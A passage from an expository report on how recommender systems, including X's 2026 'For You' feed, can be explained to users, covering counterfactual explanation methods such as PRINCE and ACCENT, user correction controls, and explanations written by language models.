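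"Because you watched videos about this illness" could be a faithful explanation of a feed, but it would still leave the user feeling misunderstood, because it reports what she did and the system has no record of why. Credit models seldom have this problem. A missed payment may also have many causes, but the bank is trying to predict repayment, whereas the recommender is supposed to find things the user wants.

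### How X assembles a feed

Large services can't run an elaborate model on every item each time somebody opens the app, so they narrow the choice in stages. X's "For You" feed is a rare case that outsiders can study. X published new code for it in January 2026, separate from the code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, and updated it in May and August. The documentation that X (2026) issued with the May version describes these steps:

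1. **Retrieval.** A component named Thunder collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. A second, Phoenix, searches the rest of the network. One neural network turns the user's interaction history and other facts about her into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and Phoenix picks the posts whose lists have the highest dot product with hers.
2. **Filtering.** The software removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user wrote or has already seen, and posts with accounts or words that she has blocked or muted.
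3. **Prediction.** A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, reads the user's history and estimates how likely she is to like each post, reply to it, share it, report it and so on.
4. **Scoring.** The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. It then adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow and of repeated posts by one author.
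5. **Selection.** The highest-scoring posts go through a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts. A separate module inserts advertisements.

Phoenix's search uses the same arithmetic as the film example, so it presents the same difficulty. The search would retrieve exactly the same posts if all the lists were rotated by the same angle.

X could explain some steps more easily than others. If a filter removes a post because the user muted a word in it, X can give her that as the whole reason. X has no such reason to give for the prediction step. It writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A hand-engineered feature is an input that an engineer defined, such as how often the user has replied to an author, so X could name it in an explanation. The transformer instead learns directly from the sequence of things the user liked,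 replied to and shared.

Engineers did keep control of the scoring step. After reading the May code, the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reported that a hand-tuned weighted sum had survived, with 22 weighted actions. X made the weights public on 13 August. By Antipov's account, they include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. With made-up probabilities for one user and two posts, the sum for these four actions looks like this:

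| Action | Weight | Chance, post A | Points, post A | Chance, post B | Points, post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| Total | | | 0.117 | | 0.120 |

Post B scores slightly higher than post A, mainly because the user is more likely to reply to it. But if she follows A's author and not B's, X multiplies B's score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.090 and puts A first. If a higher-scoring post by A's author is also among the candidates, the rule against repetition lowers A's score too, and B is ahead again, even though the two posts and the user's tastes are the same in all three cases.

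X designed the transformer so that the posts it scores cannot affect one another's predicted probabilities, but a post's place in the feed still depends on the other posts. Antipov describes another component that moves similar posts apart, deliberately giving up some of the total score for variety. If a post is missing, the reason may be that Phoenix never retrieved it, that a filter removed it, or that it scored well but other posts scored better.

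### What X published and what it kept back

The amount that outsiders can inspect has changed from one release to the next. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reviews the January version. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, tried to build the May version, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) reports one person's reading of the August version. Together with the earlier audit and Antipov's article, they give this picture of the ranking stage:

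| Release | Weights for the predicted actions | Ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Listed in the documentation of a companion repository | Trained parameters missing |
| September 2025 | 30 weights, all with a placeholder value of zero | Runs on a service outside the release |
| January 2026 | Missing | Code without trained parameters |
| May 2026 | Missing; the code refers to them by name | Code and a small trained model |
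| August 2026 | Published | Production code, but only a small trained model |

The January release contained no training data. In August X added synthetic data for experiments, which lets a programmer run the software but does not show how real users behave. The small model from May has two transformer layers. X acknowledges in its documentation that the production model has more layers and works with longer lists of numbers, but does not give figures.

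A user who wants to know why post B was third in her feed this morning can now look up the formula and most of the numbers in it, but not the 3% chance that she would reply, because that comes from the production model. To reproduce it, she would need the model's trained parameters, her history in the form X stores it, and the posts that were available at that moment. Some settings also depend on which experimental group she is in.

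If X handed over all of this, she could check the 3% but would still not know the reason for it. The computer scientist John Thickstun, quoted by Dataconomy, argues that decisions in such systems are moving "out of view or understanding of even the internal engineers", because neural networks now make them. The film service's latent factors pose the same problem, but these networks involve far more numbers and more complicated steps between them.

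Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X uses a language model to help detect coordinated spam among replies. If fixed checks confirm the detection, the software sets the reply's score to zero, whatever the transformer predicted. X withheld the language model's instructions, which are ordinary text, to make the system harder to game, according to a note in the code. The published code also contains rules that few users would guess. For example, the detector ignores replies in a thread whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers, so whether a reply is at risk depends on who started the thread.

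Comparison with the 2023 code suggests that feeds are becoming harder to explain even as companies publish more. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 release "highly redacted", but it contained rules that a person could read and repeat. Bekavac and Mayer found that it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. An author could therefore have been told whether paying increased her reach. By 2025 those multipliers no longer ran, and the checkmark had become one of many inputs to a ranking model that X did not release. It may now raise or lower a post's score, and nobody can tell from the code by how much.

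Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such dead ends, where the running code depends on a model, a setting or a list that X did not publish. They also found 36 references to settings in 2023 code that the 2025 feed no longer uses, so a careful reader could easily describe a rule that had stopped operating. They did not audit the 2026 code, and the August release fills some of the gaps they found, notably the missing weights. But as they caution, outsiders still can't confirm that the code a company publishes is the code it runs.

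When X first opened its code in 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, promised that anyone interested could "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The August release helps explain how the feed works in general, but it does not meet that standard for a particular user. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argued after the first release that feeds built to maximise engagement follow a familiar template, so their code reveals little. It argued that companies should more importantly publish how they configure the template, including what they count as engagement. X has now published much of that configuration.

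### What the platform is trying to achieve

The weights also reflect a decision about what the feed is for. X chose to add up predicted clicks, replies and shares and subtract predicted complaints, rather than try to show people the posts they would later be glad to have read. A user who asks "Why is this at the top?" may want to know about that choice more than about the predicted probabilities.

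In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) classify the objectives that can guide a platform's recommendations. They use independent advice as the benchmark and list 15 other objectives that may make recommendations differ from it.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value for the platform | Earning from third parties' transactions; earning from its own offers; extracting surplus from users; sponsored recommendations; creating space for advertising; learning preferences |
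| Future value for the platform | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on its ecosystem; preserving its position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; integrity and safety |

A film service might put a thriller at the top of a viewer's recommendations because she will probably enjoy it, because the service produced it, because her reaction will show whether she likes thrillers, or for all three reasons at once. Franck and Peitz note that users often can't tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid for its position, or because the platform favours its own products.

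Reading the code doesn't necessarily reveal the objective, either. Franck and Peitz write of an "inferential gap" between a platform's design choices and its aims. For example, X's August code lifts some posts with few views towards roughly the fifteenth or sixteenth place, under settings that include limits of 1,000 views and 1,000 followers. The rule would look the same whether X wanted to be fair to newcomers, to collect data on posts that nobody has reacted to yet, or to keep new authors from giving up.

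This makes recommendations different from the loan decision, where the bank's aim is fairly clear even if its model is not. An explanation such as "because you follow similar accounts" can describe the calculation accurately and still leave out the company's commercial reason for designing it that way.

### What users believe about their feeds

People who can't see how a feed works develop their own explanations of it, which researchers call folk theories. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015) and found that more than half did not know that software selected the posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends whose posts never appeared were hiding their posts or had grown distant. Public awareness may well have grown since then, but the study shows how a missing explanation can lead users to blame their friends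 for posts the software left out.

Many current theories are about suppression. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* reports that many conservative Twitter users felt the company was restricting their reach, at a time when the criteria for amplifying or restricting posts were unclear. Authors who suspect such restrictions can be right about the effect. In the August code, Antipov found safety labels that leave a post visible to the author's followers but stop X from recommending it to strangers. The author still sees the post on her profile and her regular readers still react, but few new readers arrive. The lack of new readers doesn't establish why X applied the label, and political bias is only one possible reason.

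X has begun to give authors some evidence of whether it has limited their posts' visibility. *X is testing a tool* (Bell, 2026) reported on the feature in August, and *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reported an extension in September. According to Antipov, participants in the test receive a summary of the labels that X applied to their account and posts over the past month. The summary can confirm or dispel a suspicion about labels, but it doesn't explain why an unlabelled post found few readers.

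Within a day of the weights being published, people had formed a new folk theory that one report cancels 468 likes, because a report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5. X clarified on 14 August that the weights multiply the chance that a particular viewer will report or like a post, not the number of people who have done so. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to have any effect on the total. X also disputes the belief that a group can bury a post by reporting it together. A report counts towards ranking only if the post had appeared in the home feed of the person reporting it, which excludes people who opened it from a link in a group chat.

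Other theories may once have been correct. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the feed used to favour replies but said it no longer does. A user who learned the old rule from experience would have had no sign that it had changed. She can't tell from the August weights whether the feed still favours replies, because a reply counts ten times as much as a like but is also rarer.

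Advice on when and how to post is even harder to check. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, notes that two popular tips, posting at nine in the morning and writing short sentences, are not among the published rules. The tips could still work. If X's users respond more to short sentences, the transformer may have learned to predict that, even though no line of code mentions sentence length.

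## How have recommendations been explained, and can users correct them?

Many services show a reason next to a recommendation. The reason may refer to similar people, a film the user watched earlier, a feature of the item, or a chain of facts that connects the user to it. Some reasons come from the calculation that produced the recommendation and others are produced afterwards, but they can look identical on the screen.

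### Similar users and similar items

The oldest forms of collaborative filtering are fairly easy to explain. Zhang and Chen describe two. User-based filtering predicts a missing rating as a weighted average of other people's ratings of the item, and item-based filtering averages the user's own ratings of similar items. To predict how a viewer would rate *Blade Runner*, for example, an item-based service averages the viewer's ratings of films that people in general rated similarly to it.

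| Film she rated | Her rating | Similarity to *Blade Runner* | Rating × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| *The Matrix* | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| *Notting Hill* | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 6.6 |

The prediction is 6.6 / 1.5 = 4.4 stars. "Because you liked *Alien*" is a faithful explanation, since the prediction would drop to 3.7 without that film. "Because you liked *The Matrix*" would sound just as reasonable, but her four stars for that film, the second most similar, pulled the average down. Without it, the prediction would rise to 4.7.

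A service can show the same kind of message even when its recommender never computes such an average. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, point out that similar-item explanations work with any recommender, because a developer can always find similar items with a separate measure, such as one based on the items' raw features. The three ByteDance researchers count this as an advantage because it takes only a small piece of extra software. But the explanation may then be produced after the fact and have little to do with why the item was recommended.

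In one proposed test of an explanation, the developer deletes the films it names from the training data, retrains the recommender and looks at the new ranking. The explanation scores well if the recommended film falls behind the best of the others, and badly if it stays far ahead.

A related experiment suggests that the past items most similar to a recommendation are often not its most important causes. In *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations*, Tan, Ge and colleagues (2023) tested two neural recommenders that process a user's history in order. They deleted past items one at a time until a particular recommendation disappeared. Starting with the most similar items took about 1.6 to 3 times as many deletions as searching for the deletions with the most effect.

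### Features that reviewers mention

An explanation such as "this phone has the long battery life you care about" may tell a shopper more than one that only names another phone. *Explicit factor models for explainable recommendation based on phrase-level sentiment analysis* (2014), by Yongfeng Zhang, Guokun Lai and colleagues, describes how to produce explanations based on product features from reviews. According to notes on the software from Rutgers University, the model needs triplets of a feature, an opinion and a sentiment, such as "battery", "long-lasting" and "positive". From these it learns which features each user cares about and how well each product does on them. It can also advise a user against a product and name the feature that led to the advice.

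The model matches some of its factors to these features, which gives them a meaning that ordinary latent factors lack. But it also keeps hidden factors because they help it predict accurately. In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a shopper's interest is 0.9 in batteries and 0.3 in cameras, and the model multiplies each number by a phone's quality on that feature.

| Part of the score | Phone 1 | Phone 2 |
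|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 |
| Camera | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| Hidden factors | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Total | 1.47 | 1.61 |

Phone 2 ranks first, and its battery adds more to its score than any other feature. "We recommend this phone for its battery" would therefore describe part of the calculation accurately. But it would not explain well why Phone 2 beat Phone 1, since Phone 1 has the better battery and Phone 2 won on hidden factors. Such feature explanations are partly faithful, to a degree that depends on how much of the score comes from hidden factors.

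### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a network of facts. In *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019) built graphs from Amazon data that link users, products, brands, categories and words from reviews through facts such as "this user bought this product" or "this brand makes this product". A path through the graph can serve as an explanation. For example, a user bought a shampoo, and the brand that makes it also makes the conditioner that the shop now recommends.

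Some earlier systems chose the product first and then looked for a path to it, so their paths were post hoc. Xian and colleagues wanted the search for a path to produce the recommendation. Their method, PGPR, works as follows:

1. Learn a list of numbers for every point and every kind of link, so that a user's numbers plus the numbers for "bought" come close to the numbers of products she bought.
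2. Use reinforcement learning to train a software agent that starts at a user and walks up to three steps through the graph. The agent earns a reward only if it ends at a product, and the reward is larger the better that product's numbers match the user's.
3. Have the trained agent sample 125 or 200 paths for each user, depending on the dataset.
4. If several paths lead to one product, keep the path the agent was most likely to take.
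5. Rank the products by their rewards and show each one with its path.

On four Amazon datasets, this produced better recommendations than seven other methods. The agent reached between 37 and 121 different products per user on average.

The path is partly a cause of the recommendation, because PGPR can't recommend a product that the agent never reaches, but it doesn't explain the ranking. The reward in step 5 depends only on the user and the final product, so the conditioner would get the same reward if the agent had reached it through another customer who bought both items. Xian and colleagues also report that ranking products directly by learned numbers, without any walk, gave slightly better recommendations than PGPR. This suggests that the path mainly determines which products are considered, and the numbers largely determine which of them are recommended.

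Developers also influence the form of explanations. According to *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024), PGPR relies on path patterns that people define in advance, and defining them takes time and expertise and may be impossible for long paths. Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023) write in *Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* that the software then usually inserts the chosen path into a sentence template.

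Paths can also expose other people. In *PRINCE*, Ghazimatin, Balalau and colleagues (2019) give the example of a shop that recommends an item because the user follows someone who bought a similar one. Removing the name may not help, since a user who follows only a few people can often guess who it was. If the shop hides every path that includes another person, the remaining explanations may no longer show the true cause. About three quarters of the 500 crowd workers they surveyed objected to appearing in other people's explanations or wanted to be anonymous.

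### Removing past actions

Ghazimatin and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining a recommendation only through the user's own actions. They look for the smallest set of past actions whose removal would have changed the top recommendation. This is a counterfactual explanation like the loan applicant's, but it uses past actions instead of income and debts.

Suppose a viewer has watched films A, B and C, and each adds points to two films she hasn't seen, X and Y.

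| Past film | Points for X | Points for Y | Contribution to X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Suppose a service recommends X to a user who has watched A, B and C. Without A, Y would lead X by 0.6 to 0.4. Without B, X would still lead by 0.6 to 0.55, and without C it would lead by 0.8 to 0.25. The service can therefore tell her that it would have recommended Y if she had not watched A.

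The last column determines the answer. Suppose she had also watched a film D that gave 0.6 points to both X and Y. D would be X's largest source of points, but removing it would not change X's lead over Y. D would therefore top a list of the most important past films, but A would still be the counterfactual explanation.

This search is easy because each film's points stay the same when the others are removed. Real recommenders are seldom this simple. PRINCE, a method by Ghazimatin and colleagues, works on recommenders that use personalised PageRank, which rank items by how often an imaginary walker visits them. The walker starts at the user and follows random links through a graph of users, items and reviews, with a 15% chance at each step of jumping back to the user. If PRINCE deletes the user's link to one item, the walker follows the user's other links more often, so all the scores change.

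Trying every possible set of deletions would take too long, since a user with 30 past actions has more than a billion sets. Ghazimatin and colleagues found a shortcut. They prove that after any deletion, an item's score is the product of two parts. One part is the same for all items, so it makes no difference to whether X or Y comes first. The other part is a sum over the actions that remain. X stays ahead of Y as long as

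Σ w × [s(X) − s(Y)] > 0

where w is the weight of the user's link to a past item, and s(X) and s(Y) are the scores of X and Y for a walker who starts at that past item, in a graph without any of the user's links. These terms stay fixed whatever PRINCE deletes, just like the last column of the film table. PRINCE sorts them, deletes the action with the largest term first and stops when the sum turns negative. It does this for each possible replacement and keeps the smallest set it finds, which the proof guarantees is the smallest there is.

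PRINCE was tested on 500 users from Amazon and 500 from the book site Goodreads, each with 10 to 100 past actions. With five items under consideration, the explanations averaged 3.4 actions for Amazon and 1.7 for Goodreads. PRINCE took about a millisecond per explanation if the necessary scores were ready, but about a minute on the Amazon data if it had to compute them first.

In one Amazon case, PRINCE attributed a baby stroller recommendation to the user's high rating of a storage unit for baby things. A simpler method removed the actions that contributed most to the stroller's own score, without comparing the stroller to a replacement. It had to remove five actions, starting with one involving a men's hair paste.

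The size of the explanation depends on how many replacements the service considers. On the Amazon data, the average fell from 5.1 actions with three items under consideration to 1.8 with twenty, because having more alternatives makes it easier to find one that can outrank the recommended item. Ghazimatin and colleagues therefore restrict the search to items that already rank highly for the user. Otherwise, an arbitrary product might rank first and make the explanation trivial.

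A removal explanation leaves out how other people's behaviour contributed to the recommendation. Ghazimatin and colleagues accept this because the user can't change what strangers do. Their explanations faithfully describe the effect of her own actions, which is probably what she needs if she wants different recommendations.

### Removal from a neural network

Neural recommenders are harder to explain this way because the user's past actions are usually part of the training data. Those actions have shaped the model's parameters together with everyone else's, so the service cannot remove their influence by deleting a link. To find out what the model would recommend if the user had never watched film A, the service would have to retrain it without that record. For a user who has watched 100 films, testing the removal of each film and each pair of films would take 5,050 training runs.

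Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If a model has learned its parameters θ from n training examples, removing example z changes them by approximately

(1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here L is the model's error on the example, and its gradient ∇L measures how that error changes with the parameters. H, the Hessian matrix, measures the curvature of the average error over all the data as the parameters change. The greater the curvature, the less removing one example can shift the parameters.

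A model with one parameter illustrates both the method and its error. Suppose a service predicts that everyone will give a film its average rating. The ratings so far are 5, 4 and 3, so the parameter is 4. If L is half the squared error, the gradient for the rating of 5 is 4 − 5 = −1, and H is 1. The formula gives a change of −1/3, so the estimated average without that rating is 3.67. The true average of 4 and 3 is 3.5. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because removing one of three ratings is a large change. With thousands of ratings, the error in this model would be negligible.

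*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, a method that uses influence functions to estimate how much each of a user's past actions contributes to the recommended item's lead over each possible replacement. For each replacement, it removes the largest contributors until the estimated lead is gone. It then shows the user the smallest set of removed actions it found. For example, it might tell a user who was recommended *The Godfather II* that the system would have recommended *Apt Pupil* instead if she had not watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*.

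Researchers can check such a message by retraining the model without the films it names and seeing whether the predicted replacement becomes the top recommendation. Tran and colleagues did this with explanations they generated for 452 users of the film site MovieLens. In *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with recommendations for 100 users and added data from Yelp, where people review restaurants and other businesses. The results varied widely.

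| Test | Recommender | Data | Explanations that held after retraining | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | NCF | MovieLens | 57–58% | 4.6–4.7 |
| Tran and colleagues | RCF, which also uses relations between films | MovieLens | 82% | 2.7–2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | NCF | MovieLens | 53–54% | 9.8–9.9 |
| Liu and colleagues | NCF | Yelp | 27–29% | 11.7–12.7 |

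Each range covers tests with 5, 10 and 20 candidate items. A failed explanation may still have been right that the top recommendation would change, if a third film came first instead of the predicted one. But it named the wrong replacement, and the user had no way to know.

Tran and colleagues identify two sources of error in ACCENT. To save time, ACCENT assumes that removing an action affects only the numbers for the user and the item involved, though it can affect others. It also adds up the separate influences of several actions, which sometimes overstates their combined effect, so it stops before it has removed enough. The researchers suggest retraining once after the search to check the answer, and removing more actions if it fails. That takes far fewer training runs than testing every set of actions, but it would still take a lot of computation for a service with millions of users.

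A form of retraining that takes less computation didn't work. Liu and colleagues trained a simpler recommender on all the data, then continued the training without the action they wanted to remove. At most 10% of the resulting explanations proved correct. They reason that the model had already learned from the action and that further training did not undo this.

They also found that ACCENT's explanations tended to get worse as the recommender got more accurate. They suggest this may be because a poor model scores its first choice only slightly above the alternatives, so almost any removal can change the recommendation. The gap is larger in a good model, so changing the recommendation requires better estimates of influence. If this holds more widely, this method will work worst on the recommenders that companies most want to use.

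Recommenders that take the user's history as input for each recommendation avoid some of these errors. With the models that Tan and colleagues studied, a past film can be blanked out of the input and the model run again without retraining. Their best search method removed 3.5 interactions on average and took about four seconds per explanation. The result is exact for the model as it stands, but narrower in scope than ACCENT's, because the model's parameters still contain whatever it learned from the user's films during training.

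### Whose actions get the blame

Even a true removal explanation can feel wrong to the user. Hasami and Mansoury (2025), in *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models*, found that ACCENT's explanations can be skewed towards popular items. They attribute this to popular items appearing in many more interactions, which means training adjusts the model for them more often and gives them more influence over its predictions. A viewer who mostly watches obscure documentaries may therefore be told that a recommendation came from the one blockbuster she watched with friends.

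Their remedy uses a language model to describe the user's tastes in under 300 words. The software finds the films whose removal would change this description most, treats them as out of character and excludes them before running ACCENT. They tested this on 500 users in each of two datasets, half with niche tastes and half who favoured blockbusters. The films in the explanations were generally closer in popularity to those the users normally watched, but most of the improvements were not statistically significant. For niche users in the Amazon data, one of the two measures got clearly worse. On MovieLens, ACCENT found no explanation in 21% of cases, up from 15%.

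The filter could also make explanations more plausible while leaving out what the user needs to know. If the blockbuster she watched with friends really did change her recommendations, it is the film she would most want to delete, but the filter would omit it from the explanation because it doesn't fit her tastes.

Assigning blame for a recommendation is more delicate when several people share it, such as a family choosing a film. *Explaining Group Recommendations via Counterfactuals* (Stratigi, Bikakis and Stefanidis, 2026) extends removal explanations to such groups. Its test system predicts each member's score for each item, averages the scores and lists the ten best items. An explanation is a set of items from the members' histories whose removal pushes the top item off that list. The method needs only the recommender's output, but it has to run the recommender again for each set it tries.

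They compared several ways of searching, which gave very different explanations for the same kind of group. These are averages for groups of five on MovieLens:

| Search method | Items in the explanation | Runs of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Add items in order of a relevance score until the film disappears | 134 | 134 |
| Do the same, then drop every item that proves unnecessary | 2.9 | 265 |
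| Search exhaustively within a small window of the ranked items | 1.3 | 243 |

A list of 134 films is too long to be a useful explanation, even though removing those films does make the recommendation disappear. Short explanations can single out one group member, because a set of one or two films may come entirely from that person's history. Stratigi and colleagues warn that this person might feel the system is biased against her. They include a fairness score based on how evenly the explanation's items are spread among members. The shortest explanations scored best, but the score uses absolute numbers of items, so long lists tend to do badly even if they include everyone's films. The score also doesn't measure whether members would mind being identified as the reason for a recommendation.

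### From explanation to correction

A removal explanation shows the user what she could delete, so it can also serve as a control. Tan and colleagues propose putting a "revoke" button next to each explanation. If the user clicks it, the service ignores the films named in the explanation, and the recommendation disappears. They also propose showing a message when she likes or watches something new, listing the items this will add to her future recommendations. She can then tell the service not to count the new like or view.

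The button can also remove items the user may have wanted to keep. Tan and colleagues measured how precisely it removed a single unwanted item, with a score of 100% if no other item left the list and 50% if one other did. In lists of ten, their best search method scored between 37% and 50%, depending on the recommender and dataset, so a viewer who removes one film will often lose another.

In their simulation of the second control, ignoring every user's next action made the recommendations less accurate, because the models lost useful information. Ignoring it only for users who showed no interest in the new recommendations that action prompted usually improved accuracy slightly for those users. All of these tests used recorded data, so they don't show whether real people would use the buttons or choose well.

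An unfaithful explanation is especially harmful when users rely on it to correct their recommendations. If a service used ACCENT with the NCF model, a viewer could delete every film the explanation named and still not get the promised result in more than four cases out of ten. She might reasonably conclude that the delete button doesn't work.

### Telling the recommender what to change

Users can also correct a recommender by stating what they want. Tan and colleagues review earlier systems in which people set the importance of features, reordered their recommendations or, in one music service, edited their own profiles. They object that people can't always describe their tastes accurately and that stated preferences can go out of date. Users also often don't know what a setting will do.

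Large platforms now offer similar controls, several of which Trattner lists in his opinion piece. Instagram lets people adjust topics across its main feed, short videos and Explore page. TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls for Facebook that let users describe their interests and complaints in their own words, which a language model interprets. Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. On Threads, another Meta service, people can address the algorithm in a public post.

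Most people find written instructions easier than menus. Trattner's example is a reader who wants to keep her local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos. Few menus would let her separate the source, subject and style of coverage that this request combines. But a language model can misinterpret the request, for example by hiding the newspaper's own report on a flood or by still showing disaster videos from accounts it doesn't classify as news. Trattner argues that the platform should show the user how it interpreted her request and let her correct the interpretation.

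Such a control also doesn't explain why the videos appeared. If the reader saw too many of them because she once watched a whole series about earthquakes, a removal explanation could lead her to that series. With a written instruction, she must notice the pattern herself and describe it.

### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Most users who make a request will later do something that conflicts with it. A person who has asked for fewer stories about an illness may still click on one. The effect of that click depends on how the platform stores the request. In the film example, the viewer could try to remove X in three ways. Suppose she later watches another film, E, which adds 0.3 points to X and nothing to Y.

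| Correction | Scores after the correction | Scores after she watches E |
|---|---|---|
| The service counts her request as −0.3 points for X | X 0.6, Y 0.7 | X 0.9, Y 0.7 |
| The service removes film A from her history | X 0.4, Y 0.6 | X 0.7, Y 0.6 |
| The service blocks X with a filter | X blocked, Y 0.7 | X blocked, Y 0.7 |

All three corrections work at first, but only the filter still works after E. With the first method, her new behaviour outweighs her request. With the second, the service has discarded the old evidence that she would like X, but it can collect new evidence at any time.

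Meta says it combines users' instructions with its existing signals, which fits the first row best. Instagram's option to reset recommendations is closer to the second row, because personalisation starts again from later interactions. TikTok says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely. A user who reads "not interested" as a promise like the one in the third row may therefore be disappointed even when the control works as designed.

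Trattner argues that users should be able to correct their profiles deliberately, and that these corrections should count for more than what they watch. He distinguishes between showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice. He thinks a platform may keep adapting after a request to show less, but that a pause or exclusion should last as long as the platform said it would unless the user changes it, even if the user clicks on a related article. He also wants platforms to say what will replace the removed stories, since a feed without illness stories, for example, still needs some rule for choosing others.

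This seems right for topics that people find painful, where an unwanted recommendation does more harm than a missed one, but it is less clear for ordinary tastes. Someone who excludes cookery videos in January and watches ten of them in June has probably changed her mind, yet under a strict rule she would get no recommendations for them until she remembered to change the setting. A platform could keep the exclusion but ask her whether she still wants it.

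Nobody can judge these controls properly from a single session. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. The baseline matters because feeds also change without such requests. Suppose illness stories make up 20% of a user's feed when she asks for fewer, and 8% a month later. If they also fall to 8% for similar users who stopped reading about illness but made no request, her request had no effect. An audit should also include some users who click on a related story after making the request, because a platform that merely weighs instructions against behaviour is most likely to bring the topic back then.

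## Do explanations written by language models describe the recommender?

A language model can replace a stock phrase like "because you liked *Alien*" with a sentence written for one viewer and one film, such as "You'll enjoy the slow-building dread and the believable crew." The sentence may be true of the film, but a recommender that uses latent factors has no record of dread or crews. Whether the sentence describes the recommender depends on what information the developer gave the language model and what kind of text the model was trained to write.

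### Learning from reviews

Researchers trained the early systems on customer reviews because reviews contain detailed opinions about particular qualities of an item. *ELIXIR* (Kabongo, Guigue and Lemberger, 2025) describes several of these systems. NRT uses a recurrent neural network, an older design that handles text one word at a time, to predict a user's rating of an item and write a short text about it. PETER does both with a transformer. PEPLER builds on PETER but starts from GPT-2, a language model that had already learned general English.

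ELIXIR also predicts ratings and writes reviews. Leaving aside its ratings for separate aspects of an item, it learns by reducing two kinds of error:

(r − r̂)² and −(1/n) × Σ log P(yₖ | user, item, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Here r is the real rating, r̂ is the predicted one, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the review the user wrote. The first error grows when the predicted rating is wrong, and the second grows when the model gives a low probability to the user's words.

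The rating and the text depend on the same learned numbers for the user and the item, but nothing else connects them. Suppose the system predicts 4.5 stars for a hotel mainly because this guest rates everything highly. The text may praise the breakfast because reviews of this hotel usually do. This mismatch would not increase the error in either the predicted rating or the generated text.

Reviews are also a poor model for explanations. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) show how they turn a review of a sweater into a reference explanation. The customer writes that they bought the sweater as a gift for a sister and have shopped with the brand for years, and that the design is cute, the material feels cheap and the size is right. The software keeps the comments on design, material and size, and drops everything else as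 noise. But the gift was the reason for the purchase, and a recommender could have used the customer's history with the brand. The remaining opinions can't have caused the recommendation, because the customer wrote them after buying the sweater.

Zhang, Teng and Gao (2026), in *Sequence-aware Large Language Models for Explainable Recommendation*, similarly object that reviews emphasise an item's features over the user's reasons for choosing it. Even a perfect record of those reasons would explain why the user bought the item but not why the recommender ranked it where it did.

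### Giving a language model the recommender's numbers

*XRec* (Ma, Ren and Huang, 2024) connects the text more directly to a recommender. Its recommender learns 64 numbers for each user and each item from a graph of who interacted with what. A small network called an adapter converts these numbers into the form that Llama 2, a language model, uses for tokens. Training changes only the adapter. *XRec* then inserts the converted numbers into every layer of Llama 2, next to a prompt with the item's name and written profiles.

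The recommender's numbers do affect the explanations. When Ma and colleagues stopped inserting them into the language model's layers, the explanations matched the reference texts less well. But those reference texts are still reviews that GPT-3.5 rewrote as reasons. In one example, a reviewer on a date night praises a restaurant's food and drinks but says the service was slow at first. The rewritten version omits the service and adds a "cozy atmosphere" that the review never mentions.

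The graph recommender had no information about food or atmosphere either. Its numbers may reflect them indirectly if people who like cosy restaurants tend to visit the same ones. In that case, "cosy" is an interpretation of the numbers, much like the name "seriousness" for a latent factor.

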